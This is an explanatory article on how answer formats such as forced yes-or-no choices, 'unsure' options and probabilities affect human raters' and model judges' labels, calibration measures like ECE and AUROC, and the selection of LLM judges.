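# How response formats shape raters' labels and AI systems' reports of uncertainty

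## What raters and models are asked to report

Annotation means attaching labels to data. In AI development, a rater looks at an output, such as a chatbot's reply, and records whether it is toxic, helpful or factually correct. The rater may be a person or a model, and researchers call a language model that rates another model's outputs a model judge. Developers use the labels to train and test systems, and they often also want to know how sure the rater is. Raters may answer in formats such as a tick in one of two boxes, a level on a scale, a percentage or a word like "probably". Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, based on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews, that annotation is a kind of measurement, which makes the question and its answer options part of the measuring instrument.

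Suppose a user tells a chatbot about failing a driving test for the third time, and the chatbot replies that at least the pedestrians are safe for another month. This is a borderline output, meaning that a careful rater could defend more than one label for its toxicity. Suppose three raters judge it, and each one's inner leaning towards "toxic" is a point on a line from 0 to 1. If "unsure" covers 0.35 to 0.65, and the graded scale divides the line into seven equal levels, they would answer as follows.

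| Format | Leaning 0.45 | Leaning 0.55 | Leaning 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, no or unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Yes |
| Scale from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Probability | 45% | 55% | 95% |

If raters must answer yes or no, the two who almost agree give opposite answers, and the rater at 0.55 gives the same answer as the one at 0.95. With an "unsure" option, the two who almost agree both choose it, and the rater at 0.95 still answers yes. Asking for a probability distinguishes all three raters, but it is less clear what the probability refers to. A rater who enters 55% may mean that the reply is slightly more likely than not to break the rules, that 55 people in 100 would object to it, or that it is somewhat nasty.

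The same thing happens with real data. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people use a slider from 0 to 100 to answer items sampled from nine AI benchmarks that allow only one correct label per item. One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The benchmark's label is "unsupportive", but the average rating was 69.4 out of 100 towards supportive, with a standard deviation of 21.6.

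### From judgement to recorded answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) sets out a standard account in survey research of how people answer questions. Respondents go through four steps: they interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs, form a judgement, and select a response. In the last step, they have to map their judgement onto one of the options offered, and they may then edit their answer to fit earlier ones or to sound acceptable.

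Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, give a compact formula for the case of probability judgements:

$$R = g(X, E)$$

Here X is the rater's covert confidence, E is random error, and R is the recorded answer. The function g maps higher confidence to higher answers. Error enters both when the rater forms an opinion and when the rater translates it into a response.

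The formula extends to other formats if g depends on the format. For a yes-or-no question, g is a single cut-off, and the rater answers "yes" when X plus the error exceeds it. A seven-point scale has six cut-offs. Raters can place cut-offs differently, so two people with the same leaning of 0.55 will give different labels if one of them reserves "toxic" for anything above 0.7. Error is most likely to change an answer when the rater's leaning is near a cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.5 and normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rater whose leaning is 0.55 would answer "no" about 31% of the time, while a rater whose leaning is 0.95 would almost never do so.

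*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) uses the same picture to explain why simulated survey respondents gave different results under different formats: direct choice reduces each option to a threshold, while a probability for each option preserves degrees. It presents this as an interpretation that fits the data, without proof of the mechanism, and warns that a long run of 0-to-100 judgements may bring rounding and careless answers of its own. For human toxicity ratings, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate genuine differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to pick one option when several seem reasonable. (The set of all options a rater finds reasonable is the rater's response set.)

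The model oversimplifies in two ways. One is the assumption that X is a single number. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a person who must decide what a runaway trolley should spare. The person has strong reasons on both sides when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers, but no reason to prefer either option when choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Standard choice models reduce both situations to a score difference near zero, although conflict and indifference are very different states.

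The other is the assumption that X exists before anyone asks. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that people generate an answer on the spot, from whatever comes to mind most easily, even when the underlying attitude is stable. Changing the format could then alter the judgement itself as well as its translation. It is even harder to say what X would be for a language model. One candidate is the token probability, the probability the model assigns to the text units of its answer, which researchers can read directly from models that give access to it. The confidence the model writes in words or digits is an R. Researchers should measure whether the two match rather than assume that they do.

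### Three sources of uncertainty

If the recorded answer for the driving-test reply is 50%, the number could have at least three origins.

The item may be ambiguous. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, ask whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer "no". A Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes". Both answers are correct because the instructions do not say which reading counts. This is called rating indeterminacy. Vague instructions have the same effect, for example when they do not say how unkind a joke must be to count as toxic. Harvey and colleagues distinguish defects in the instructions from missing information in the item because the remedies differ.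 A team can rewrite its instructions, but that will not reveal who wrote a post containing a reclaimed slur, the example in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026).

A rater might also answer 50% because they lack knowledge that a dictionary would provide. They may never have seen the word "Cheesehead", for example, or have no idea whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone.

Raters may also disagree when none of them is in doubt. Ying and colleagues cite The Dress, a photograph of a dress that some viewers see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Each viewer is adamant, but the average of their answers looks like deep uncertainty about the colour.

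A slider rating of 60 may express doubt or a firm belief that something is moderately supportive. Ying and colleagues therefore collected confidence on a separate scale after each rating, and found that people often reported high confidence in ratings near the middle. On some items, including some about irony, ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and people at both ends were confident.

Telling these cases apart takes more than one round of labels. If a rater labels the same item again some weeks later and gives a different label, noise is a likely cause. If raters repeat their own answers and still differ from one another, the disagreement is probably real. Researchers rarely check this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported such a repeat measurement. They also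 cite a study of annotation managers who treated widespread low agreement as rater error and refused to pay the raters, although the task was more likely ambiguous or impossible. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, since raters can all misread an instruction in the same way.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, went further by matching the remedy to the source of uncertainty. They measured ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item, then either added context or had the raters deliberate. In the best tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% and 25.7% on their two tasks, and disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, but these figures overstate what a team should expect. A simulation is more telling, because giving every item the same remedy lowered one sort of uncertainty and raised the other, while the targeted approach lowered both.

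### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

For questions with a known answer, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. The usual definition of calibration comes from psychology. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines people as calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements to which they assign a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other probability. If only 70% of those statements are true, they are overconfident, and if 95% are true, they are underconfident. A single false statement doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated, because statements given a probability of 0.7 should be false three times in ten.

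A common summary of overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. It can be zero when confidence is too high on some answers and too low on others, so machine-learning researchers more often report expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the N answers into bins by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

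where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The idea is older than the name: Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a score of the same form that two psychologists, Adams and Adams, used in 1961.

Discrimination is a separate property, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the most intuitive reading of it: pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the correct one carries the higher confidence. With ties counting as half,

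$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

Rater A answers ten open questions, gets six right, and reports 60% confidence every time. Average confidence equals the share correct, so overconfidence is zero. All ten answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so ECE is also zero. But each of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. Using A's confidence to find the four mistakes would therefore work no better than picking answers at random. Raters B and C give the same ten answers with different confidence.

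| Rater | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on all | 15% on all | 0 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| C | 80% on three, 40% on three | 80% on two, 40% on two | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

A has the best ECE of the three, though B is plainly the most useful. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one bin covered the whole scale, all three would get a perfect score of zero.

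Some models behave much like rater A. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, identify dishes in photographs and state its confidence. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions. On photographs that had been heavily shrunk and enlarged again, the model was right 92% of the time, so its calibration looked respectable, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. Token probability on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.95. Each condition had only about 100 images, so these AUROCs rest on about eight mistakes and their exact values deserve little weight. The result on severely underexposed photographs is harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy fell to 22%, average stated confidence was still 0.87, and ECE rose to 0.65. The model had looked well calibrated on the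 resized photographs because they were easy enough for its accuracy to be close to its stated confidence.

How much discrimination is enough depends on the use. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the model would have to give up 52% of its correct ones. At 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%. (Proper scoring rules, formulas under which an honest probability earns the best expected score, take account of both calibration and discrimination.)

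### Calibration when there is no right answer

All of these measures need a known correct answer. We can check whether it rained, and we can look up that absinthe is a liqueur. The driving-test reply may have no correct answer to look up, and the majority label, which is usually used instead, is a flawed substitute.

If 60 of 100 raters call a reply toxic, a model that outputs "60% toxic" has described the raters exactly. But if the evaluator takes the majority label as the truth, the model's answer counts as correct with a confidence of only 0.6, so the model appears underconfident by 0.4. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this problem using sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A hypothetical oracle that always outputs the true distribution of human labels got an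 ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, got 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the oracle.

Baan and colleagues propose that on such items "calibrated" should mean matching the distribution of human labels, item by item. The target is a soft label, a set of probabilities over the options, and the error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares. A model that outputs 90% toxic and 10% not toxic for the driving-test reply would be off by 0.3. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

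Estimating the distribution of human ratings that a model should match takes many ratings per item, and most datasets have few. Guerdan and colleagues add, in their 2024 framework, that soft labels are a sensible target only if the raters resemble the people who will use the system and careless errors have not distorted the ratings. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. A model judge that gives "William is such a Cheesehead!" a 10% chance of being derogatory might match raters in Wisconsin much better than raters in the Netherlands.

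## What a forced yes-or-no choice does to borderline outputs

A rater who has read the guidelines carefully may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible labels for the reply about the failed driving test. The form accepts only one tick, which makes this a forced choice. Since the guidelines don't settle which one to pick, the rater decides by a slight leaning, a habit of caution, a guess at what the client wants, or a mental coin toss. If the rater ticks "not toxic", the dataset contains the same entry as it would for someone who found the joke obviously harmless. If a developer then collects several raters' ticks and keeps only the majority answer, known as the gold label, the split between raters is lost too.

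Guerdan and colleagues reproduce instructions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which include the line "If you feel uncertain about some examples, just choose the best category". They also include a warning that an automatic detector will estimate each rater's accuracy and that a low estimate may lead to disqualification. A rater who sees two defensible answers and wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to choose the one most people would choose. As a result, the labels could show more agreement than there is among the raters' actual opinions.

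### From response sets to recorded answers

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, treat the forced choice as a translation. Each rater starts with a response set, which for a yes-or-no question can be only Yes, only No, or both. Write θ for the shares of raters who hold each response set, and O for the shares of recorded answers. If raters make no errors, then

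$$O = F\theta$$

where F is the translation matrix. Each of its columns gives the chances that a rater with a particular response set will answer Yes or No when only one answer is allowed.

In their example, 20% of raters accept only Yes, 50% accept only No, and 30% accept both and split evenly when they have to choose:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.35\\0.65\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

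The recorded Yes answers come from the 20% who accept only Yes and half of the 30%, which makes 35%. The No answers come from the 50% and the other half of the 30%, which makes 65%. If the question was whether the driving-test reply is toxic, the gold label is "not toxic".

Yes is reasonable to 50% of raters (20% plus the 30% who are undecided), and No is reasonable to 80% (50% plus the same 30%). The two figures add up to 130% because the undecided raters count towards both. The forced choice understates support for each answer by 15 percentage points.

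Very different groups of raters can produce the same record. In all three groups below, undecided raters split evenly.

| Raters | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Recorded Yes / No | Find Yes reasonable | Find No reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% / 65% | 35% | 65% |
| The example above | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% / 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Mostly undecided | 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% / 65% | 70% | 100% |

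The raters in the divided group have no doubts, but they disagree about whether the reply is toxic. In the mostly undecided group, everyone could accept "not toxic", and most could accept either label.

Suppose a platform hides a reply when at least half of the raters find "toxic" a reasonable label. Under that rule, it should show the reply if its raters are the divided group, where 35% find the label reasonable, and hide it if they are the group in the example, where exactly 50% do. But 35% of the recorded answers are "toxic" in both groups, so a platform that has only those answers would show the reply either way.

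The loss also affects statistics about a chatbot. In a safety test with 100 replies, 10 might be plainly toxic, 60 plainly harmless, and 30 judged by raters like those in the example. With a cut-off of one half, the toxic share would be 10% based on the recorded answers but 40% based on the response sets.

How much support goes missing depends on how undecided raters break the tie. If b is the share of raters who accept both answers and s is the chance that such a rater ticks Yes, then

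$$\text{share who find Yes reasonable} = O_{\text{Yes}} + (1-s)\,b$$

The last term is the share of raters who would have accepted Yes but ticked No. If undecided raters always tick Yes, the term is zero and the recorded 35% is the true level of support for Yes. If they always tick No, the recorded 35% leaves out all of them.

### Why more raters do not help

Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' response sets cannot be recovered from their recorded answers to an ordinary yes-or-no question, however many ratings are collected. Their theorem assumes that raters make no errors and that each single option is a permissible response set. Given this, the recorded answers determine the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set a rater might hold has its own option. A yes-or-no question is not fully specified because it has only two options for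 three response sets (yes, no, and both).

In the matrix, the column for undecided raters, (0.5, 0.5), is half of the Yes column plus half of the No column. Thirty undecided raters therefore produce the same record as fifteen who are sure of Yes and fifteen who are sure of No. If undecided raters split unevenly, the column is still a mixture of the other two, say 80% of one and 20% of the other, so some combination of convinced raters still produces the same record. In a fully specified task, each response set has its own option, so the record is the list of response sets.

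Using ten thousand raters would make the 35% estimate more precise, but the developer still couldn't tell which row of the table applies. Soft labels that a team makes by counting forced choices have a similar limitation, because they preserve the disagreement between raters but not how undecided each rater was.

If nobody ticks the wrong box by mistake, we can infer from the recorded answers that support for Yes is at least 35%, because everyone who ticked Yes finds it reasonable. If undecided raters also split evenly, support is at most 70%, because the last row of the table has the largest possible share of undecided raters. If we don't know how they split, the upper limit is 100%, because everyone who ticked No might have accepted Yes too.

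If undecided raters split evenly between Yes and No, these limits narrow as the answers approach unanimity. If only 2% of raters tick Yes, at most 4% can be undecided, and support for Yes is at most 4%. A forced choice therefore does little harm on clear cases, unless the undecided raters heavily favor one answer.

### Choosing a model judge

Developers usually test model judges by comparing their answers with human gold labels, then use the judge that agrees most often. When people and models both answer under forced choice, agreement depends on which answers each treats as reasonable and on how each chooses when both yes and no are reasonable.

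Two hypothetical judges rate the driving-test reply many times. Judge A's response sets match those of the people in the example, but it always answers Yes when it finds both answers reasonable. Judge B never finds both reasonable. It finds only Yes reasonable in 35% of runs and only No in the other 65%. In the table, the distance for recorded answers is the total variation distance, and the distance for response sets is the sum of the squared differences in how often each answer is reasonable.

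| | Recorded Yes / No | Find Yes / No reasonable | Distance from people, recorded answers | Distance from people, response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% / 65% | 50% / 80% | | |
| Judge A | 50% / 50% | 50% / 80% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Judge B | 35% / 65% | 35% / 65% | 0 | 0.045 |

Judge B looks perfect on the recorded answers. But if the platform hides replies that at least half of raters could call toxic, B will show this one, against the judgement of the raters it is meant to stand in for, while Judge A will hide it.

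Guerdan and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal and derive a general condition from it. Two measures of agreement are certain to rank judges in the same order only if one always improves when the other does. A measure based on forced choices and one based on response sets fail this condition, because response sets can change while the recorded answers stay the same.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by running 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks covered the toxicity of online comments, whether one sentence follows from another, the quality and accuracy of news summaries, and whether a chatbot's replies were understandable and used a given fact. Each judge answered every item under two prompts, one asking for the single option that "best applies" and the other for all options that "could reasonably apply". The researchers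 ran each prompt 10 times per item to estimate how often a judge would give each answer.

Guerdan and colleagues then chose judges by various measures of agreement with people and tested the chosen judges on two practical tasks. In content filtering, a judge's decisions to show or hide items should match those implied by the human response sets. In prevalence estimation, its estimate of the share of items with some property, such as toxicity, should match the share implied by those sets. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In the illustration published with the paper's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-Mini, ranks fourth under forced choices.

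The 31% figure is the worst case and, more importantly, depends on assumptions about the human raters. Their ratings came from existing datasets that recorded forced choices but not response sets, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sets. They introduced a parameter β, the chance that a rater who chose the negative option (say, "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one, and tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the models. The experiment therefore shows how badly a team could choose if people resolve ties in certain plausible ways, but not how people actually resolve them.

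The researchers measured how the judges break ties, since they had both kinds of answer from every model. The estimates of β varied widely between judges, and between tasks for the same judge. From this the researchers infer that judges also differ from people. This follows in a limited sense, because judges that differ from each other can't all match the human raters. But one of them might, and the data do not show whether people generally lean further towards "toxic" than models do.

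For the toxicity task, the researchers also chose comments that raters had disagreed on. That makes sense for a study of borderline outputs, but the effect would probably be smaller for a moderation team whose comments are mostly clear-cut.

Simulations support the proposed mechanism. Guerdan and colleagues created 50 artificial judges and controlled how both judges and people broke ties. When judges and people leaned the same way, all of the agreement measures worked about equally well for selecting judges. When they leaned in opposite directions, selecting by measures based on majority labels gave poor judges, partly because several judges shared the top score and only some of them did the practical task well.

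A model judge may not even decide borderline cases consistently. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had model judges rate the same items repeatedly and found that the ratings were, in the worst case, almost arbitrary. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found a similar problem in aisev, a set of open-source safety tests from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, so the model's provider applied its default of 1.0 without warning. Items near the decision boundary then flipped between pass and fail across identical runs. The results of this kind of test may decide whether a system gets deployed.

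Anyone who ran those tests only once would have seen an ordinary pass or fail. Making the judge give the same verdict every time would remove the flips, but the item would be just as borderline, and the team would lose the only sign that it was.

### Are response sets a better target?

The whole argument assumes that response sets record judgments accurately and that forced choices record them less accurately. One reason to doubt this is that the two prompts ask different questions, which may explain part of the gap between the formats. A rater can be convinced that the driving-test joke is harmless and still concede that a reasonable person might call it toxic. If told to tick everything that "could reasonably apply", this rater may tick both boxes, and the tick for "toxic" would then reflect tolerance of other people's readings more than the rater's own doubt. The prompt for the news summaries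 went further and told the judge to consider "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria".

Response sets also lose information about which way raters lean, which a forced choice can keep. Raters with leanings of 0.45 and 0.55 might both tick both boxes, although they would choose different answers if they had to pick one. This matters to a developer who wants raters' best guesses.

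People can also get their own response sets wrong. They may overlook a reading, or tick a box they wouldn't defend on reflection. The full model of Guerdan and colleagues allows for this with an error matrix E, which gives the chance that a rater whose considered response set is one thing reports another:

$$O = F(E\theta^{*})$$

Here θ* stands for the shares of considered response sets. Guerdan and colleagues argue that such errors do limited damage when the aim is to rank judges, because the errors distort the human ratings that every judge is measured against but don't affect the judges' own answers. In the notes to their code, they conclude that even hastily collected, noisy response sets are good enough for choosing a judge.

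The mathematics behind this argument supports a weaker claim, that the ranking survives if the errors do not favour the worse judge by more than the better judge's true lead. The simulations met that condition because the artificial judges differed from people in random ways unrelated to the human errors. Real judges might overlook the same things people do. Suppose that a third of the undecided raters in the example overlook the toxic reading and tick only No. The reported shares are then 20% only Yes, 60% only No and 20% both, and support for Yes falls from 50% to 40%. A judge that overlooks the same reading equally often now matches the human data exactly, and beats a judge that got the considered response sets right. The error also moves the reply to the other side of a 50% cut-off. Guerdan and colleagues find that one-sided errors greatly affect estimates of how common a property is.

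The model also assumes that all raters have the same error rates and tie-breaking habits. For tie-breaking, this assumption matters less if the aim is only to describe one group. If half of the undecided raters always tick Yes and the other half always tick No, the group still splits evenly and O = Fθ still holds, with F as an average across raters. The assumption becomes a problem when a team estimates F from one group, such as cautious professional moderators, and applies it to another, such as casual users.

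An undecided rater's choice may also depend on the item. The same rater might let a mild joke pass but tick "toxic" for a possible slur. To reduce the number of ratings needed, Guerdan and colleagues estimate a single F for all items in a task, and they report that this works well. But they built their human response sets with the same β for every item in a task, so their experiment could not show whether a single F works when β varies between items.

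One practical objection to response sets is that a filter has to either show a reply or hide it. Guerdan and colleagues agree, but they leave that decision to the people responsible for the filter. Under forced choice, each undecided rater makes it privately, by an unknown rule. With response sets, raters report every answer they find reasonable, and the people responsible for the filter then choose a cut-off. A service for children might hide anything that 30% of raters could call toxic, while a forum for comedians might hide only what 70% could call toxic.

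A team could also lower the cut-off on forced-choice data, for example to 30%. That would catch the driving-test reply, but no cut-off can separate the three groups of raters in the first table, because they produce identical records.

Response sets leave the team with a choice that a forced yes-or-no question conceals. In the example, half of the raters accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic". A rule that hides whatever at least half could call toxic would hide the reply, while a rule that shows whatever at least half could call harmless would show it. With forced choices, the two rules can conflict only on an exact tie, because the shares add up to 100%. Someone has to decide whether wrongly hiding a reply is worse than wrongly showing one, since that can't be determined from the ratings.

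The extra effort for raters is harder to judge. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may even save effort on yes-or-no items, because raters don't have to agonise over ties, but that long lists of options could take more time because raters must consider each one. They did not test either claim on people. A five-level scale has 31 possible response sets. For the news summaries, which had eight human ratings each, the researchers reduced such a scale to two options to keep their estimates stable.

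### What to do with new and existing labels

For new data, Guerdan and colleagues first recommend specifying the task fully. On a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters always to choose it when they find both answers reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ordinary forced choice. Where a "maybe" option isn't practical, they recommend asking for response sets and comparing people and judges by mean squared error, which is the squared distance in the table of judges, averaged over items.

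Many teams already have thousands of yes-or-no labels and no budget to start again. They can at least check how much depends on the ties. With β as the chance that a rater who ticked No would also have accepted Yes,

$$\text{share who find Yes reasonable} = O_{\text{Yes}} + \beta\,O_{\text{No}}$$

When 35% of votes are Yes and 65% are No, support for Yes reaches one half at a β of about 0.23. The team can then judge whether nearly one in four "not toxic" votes plausibly came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". An item with only 5% Yes votes would need a β of 0.47 to reach the same cut-off, so its label is much less likely to change. If the ranking of judges also stays the same for every plausible β, the forced-choice labels are good enough.

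Measuring β is better than guessing it. Guerdan and colleagues advise collecting about 100 paired ratings, in which the same person gives both a forced choice and a response set for an item. That may be enough to compare judges across a whole dataset, but it is a small sample for deciding individual cases. If 65 of the 100 raters tick No and 15 of those would also have accepted Yes, β is 0.23, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. Support for Yes on an item with a 35/65 split could then be from about 43% to 57%, a range that includes the cut-off.

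A team that can't collect new ratings should compare the judge's full distribution of answers with the human one, not just the majority labels. To measure the difference, Guerdan and colleagues favour Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions, in a draft of the paper, but recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which doesn't, in the notes to the code. Neither measure can identify the undecided raters from the recorded answers, so a judge that breaks ties differently from people may still get an unfairly poor score.

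## Unsure options, ties and probability labels

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer an option like the "maybe" that Guerdan and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no questions. A rater who ticks "maybe", "unsure" or "don't know" may have no answer, or may be able to work one out but prefer not to. Offering the option loses good answers if most of these raters are avoiding work, while omitting it adds guesses to the dataset if most have no answer.

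### Doubt or saved effort?

In 1979 the survey researchers Schuman and Presser described a large group of "floaters", people who say "don't know" when the question lists it. They called their understanding of these people "rudimentary". In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues offered an explanation based on face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They argued that listing "don't know" encourages satisficing, settling for an easy answer to avoid the effort of forming an opinion. In their data, people gave fewer opinions when the option was listed, but the quality of the remaining opinions did not improve. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

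The two explanations predict different results. Suppose 100 people rate the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!". Sixty call it harmless, 20 call it derogatory, and 20 would choose "don't know" if they could. If those 20 have never seen the word and have to answer anyway, ten may guess each way, which lowers the harmless share from 75% (60 of the 80 with an opinion) to 70%. But if the 20 only wanted to save effort, their opinions are probably much like everyone else's, so they would split 15 to 5 and the share would stay at 75%.

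In *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Elkjær and Wlezien made this comparison by asking 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies and giving a random half a "don't know" option as well. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time overall, and 38.5% of the time on the federal estate tax. Losing 15% of the answers makes a poll's margin of error about 8% wider, and losing 38.5% makes it about 28% wider.

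Leaving out the "don't know" option moved results towards 50–50 by only one percentage point on average, which could be chance. The effect was larger among people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when the option was missing, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Their answers also shifted by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points on abortion, while well-informed people's answers hardly changed. Three statistically significant shifts out of eight are more than chance would usually produce. But answers on three other policies did not shift as predicted, including a cut in capital gains tax, on which 20% had answered "don't know". People without an opinion may not guess at random, since the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

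People who gave an opinion even though they had a "don't know" option were also surer of it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien see this as evidence that the option removes people who are unsure. It also fits Krosnick's account, because people with weak but real preferences have the least reason to make the effort. When asked about the estate tax again, this time without the option, one participant wrote that their answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

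A "don't know" option therefore helps a labelling team most when raters may not know something they need, such as the meaning of a slang word. When all raters understand the item, the option will mostly reduce the number of answers the team gets.

Middle options are harder to interpret. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) point out in *Middle Alternatives Revisited* that a midpoint can attract people with a neutral opinion, people with no opinion, and people who lean one way but don't want to work out which. Offering "in between" and "can't tell" as separate answers would at least distinguish raters who find a reply mildly nasty from those who have no opinion.

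In AI research, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, side with the defenders of "unsure". They showed 480 people images of digits and had them mark "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Without a comparison group that lacked the "unsure" option, they could not test directly whether it invites low effort, but their results indirectly support the defenders. Image classifiers trained only on the majority label, which doesn't record who was unsure, still gave that label less probability on images where more people had marked "unsure" (rank correlations from −0.34 to −0.47). Raters marking "unsure" at random to save time would not produce this pattern, but raters saving effort mainly on the hard images could.

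Whoever converts the marks to probabilities also has to decide how much an "unsure" counts. Suppose a rater marks "yes" for 7 and "unsure" for 1. If both marks count equally, the rater's label gives 7 a probability of 50%. If "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", the probability is 67%. Pavlovic and colleagues tried both rules and got similar results. Neither rule accounts for some people saying "unsure" much more readily than others.

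### Raters seldom volunteer an unlisted answer

Leaving "don't know" off the form and letting raters skip questions doesn't seem to avoid the dispute. Elkjær and Wlezien allowed skipping in both halves of their experiment, and in the half without a "don't know" option, people skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. People are also reluctant to give a middle answer that isn't offered. Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, reports that 11% to 49% of respondents in telephone surveys would choose a middle answer if the interviewer offered it, but would not volunteer it.

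Even inviting people to answer freely may not help. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung and Demberg (2024) studied how people label the relation between two passages when no word such as "because" connects them. In an existing corpus of about 6,500 such pairs, workers had typed any connecting word that seemed to fit. If the word was ambiguous, as "while" is, they chose a clearer one from a list. Yung and Demberg had the whole corpus relabelled as a forced choice among 28 connecting words, one for each relation.

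Both rounds had about ten workers per item. Workers gave an average of 4.3 different labels per item under free choice and 6.3 under forced choice. Entropy, which measures how evenly the labels spread over the options, was 0.353 under free choice and 0.460 under forced choice. In one passage from *The Hobbit*, Bilbo hurries after Gollum with his head in a whirl, and the text then says that his ring seems to make him invisible. The winning label was the relation that "and" expresses under free choice, and that the two things happen at the same time under forced choice. Both are reasonable, but a worker who has to think of a word will probably think of a common one, while a list shows the others too.

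More variety could also mean more mistakes. The original project removed workers who performed poorly while it was collecting labels, and the second round did not. But 60 people labelled plenty of items in both rounds, and every one of them used more relations when choosing from the list, so differences between the two groups of workers can't explain the whole result. People might still have chosen labels from the list that they couldn't defend. Yung and Demberg suggest dropping labels that get very few votes, which would remove some errors but also some rare, valid readings.

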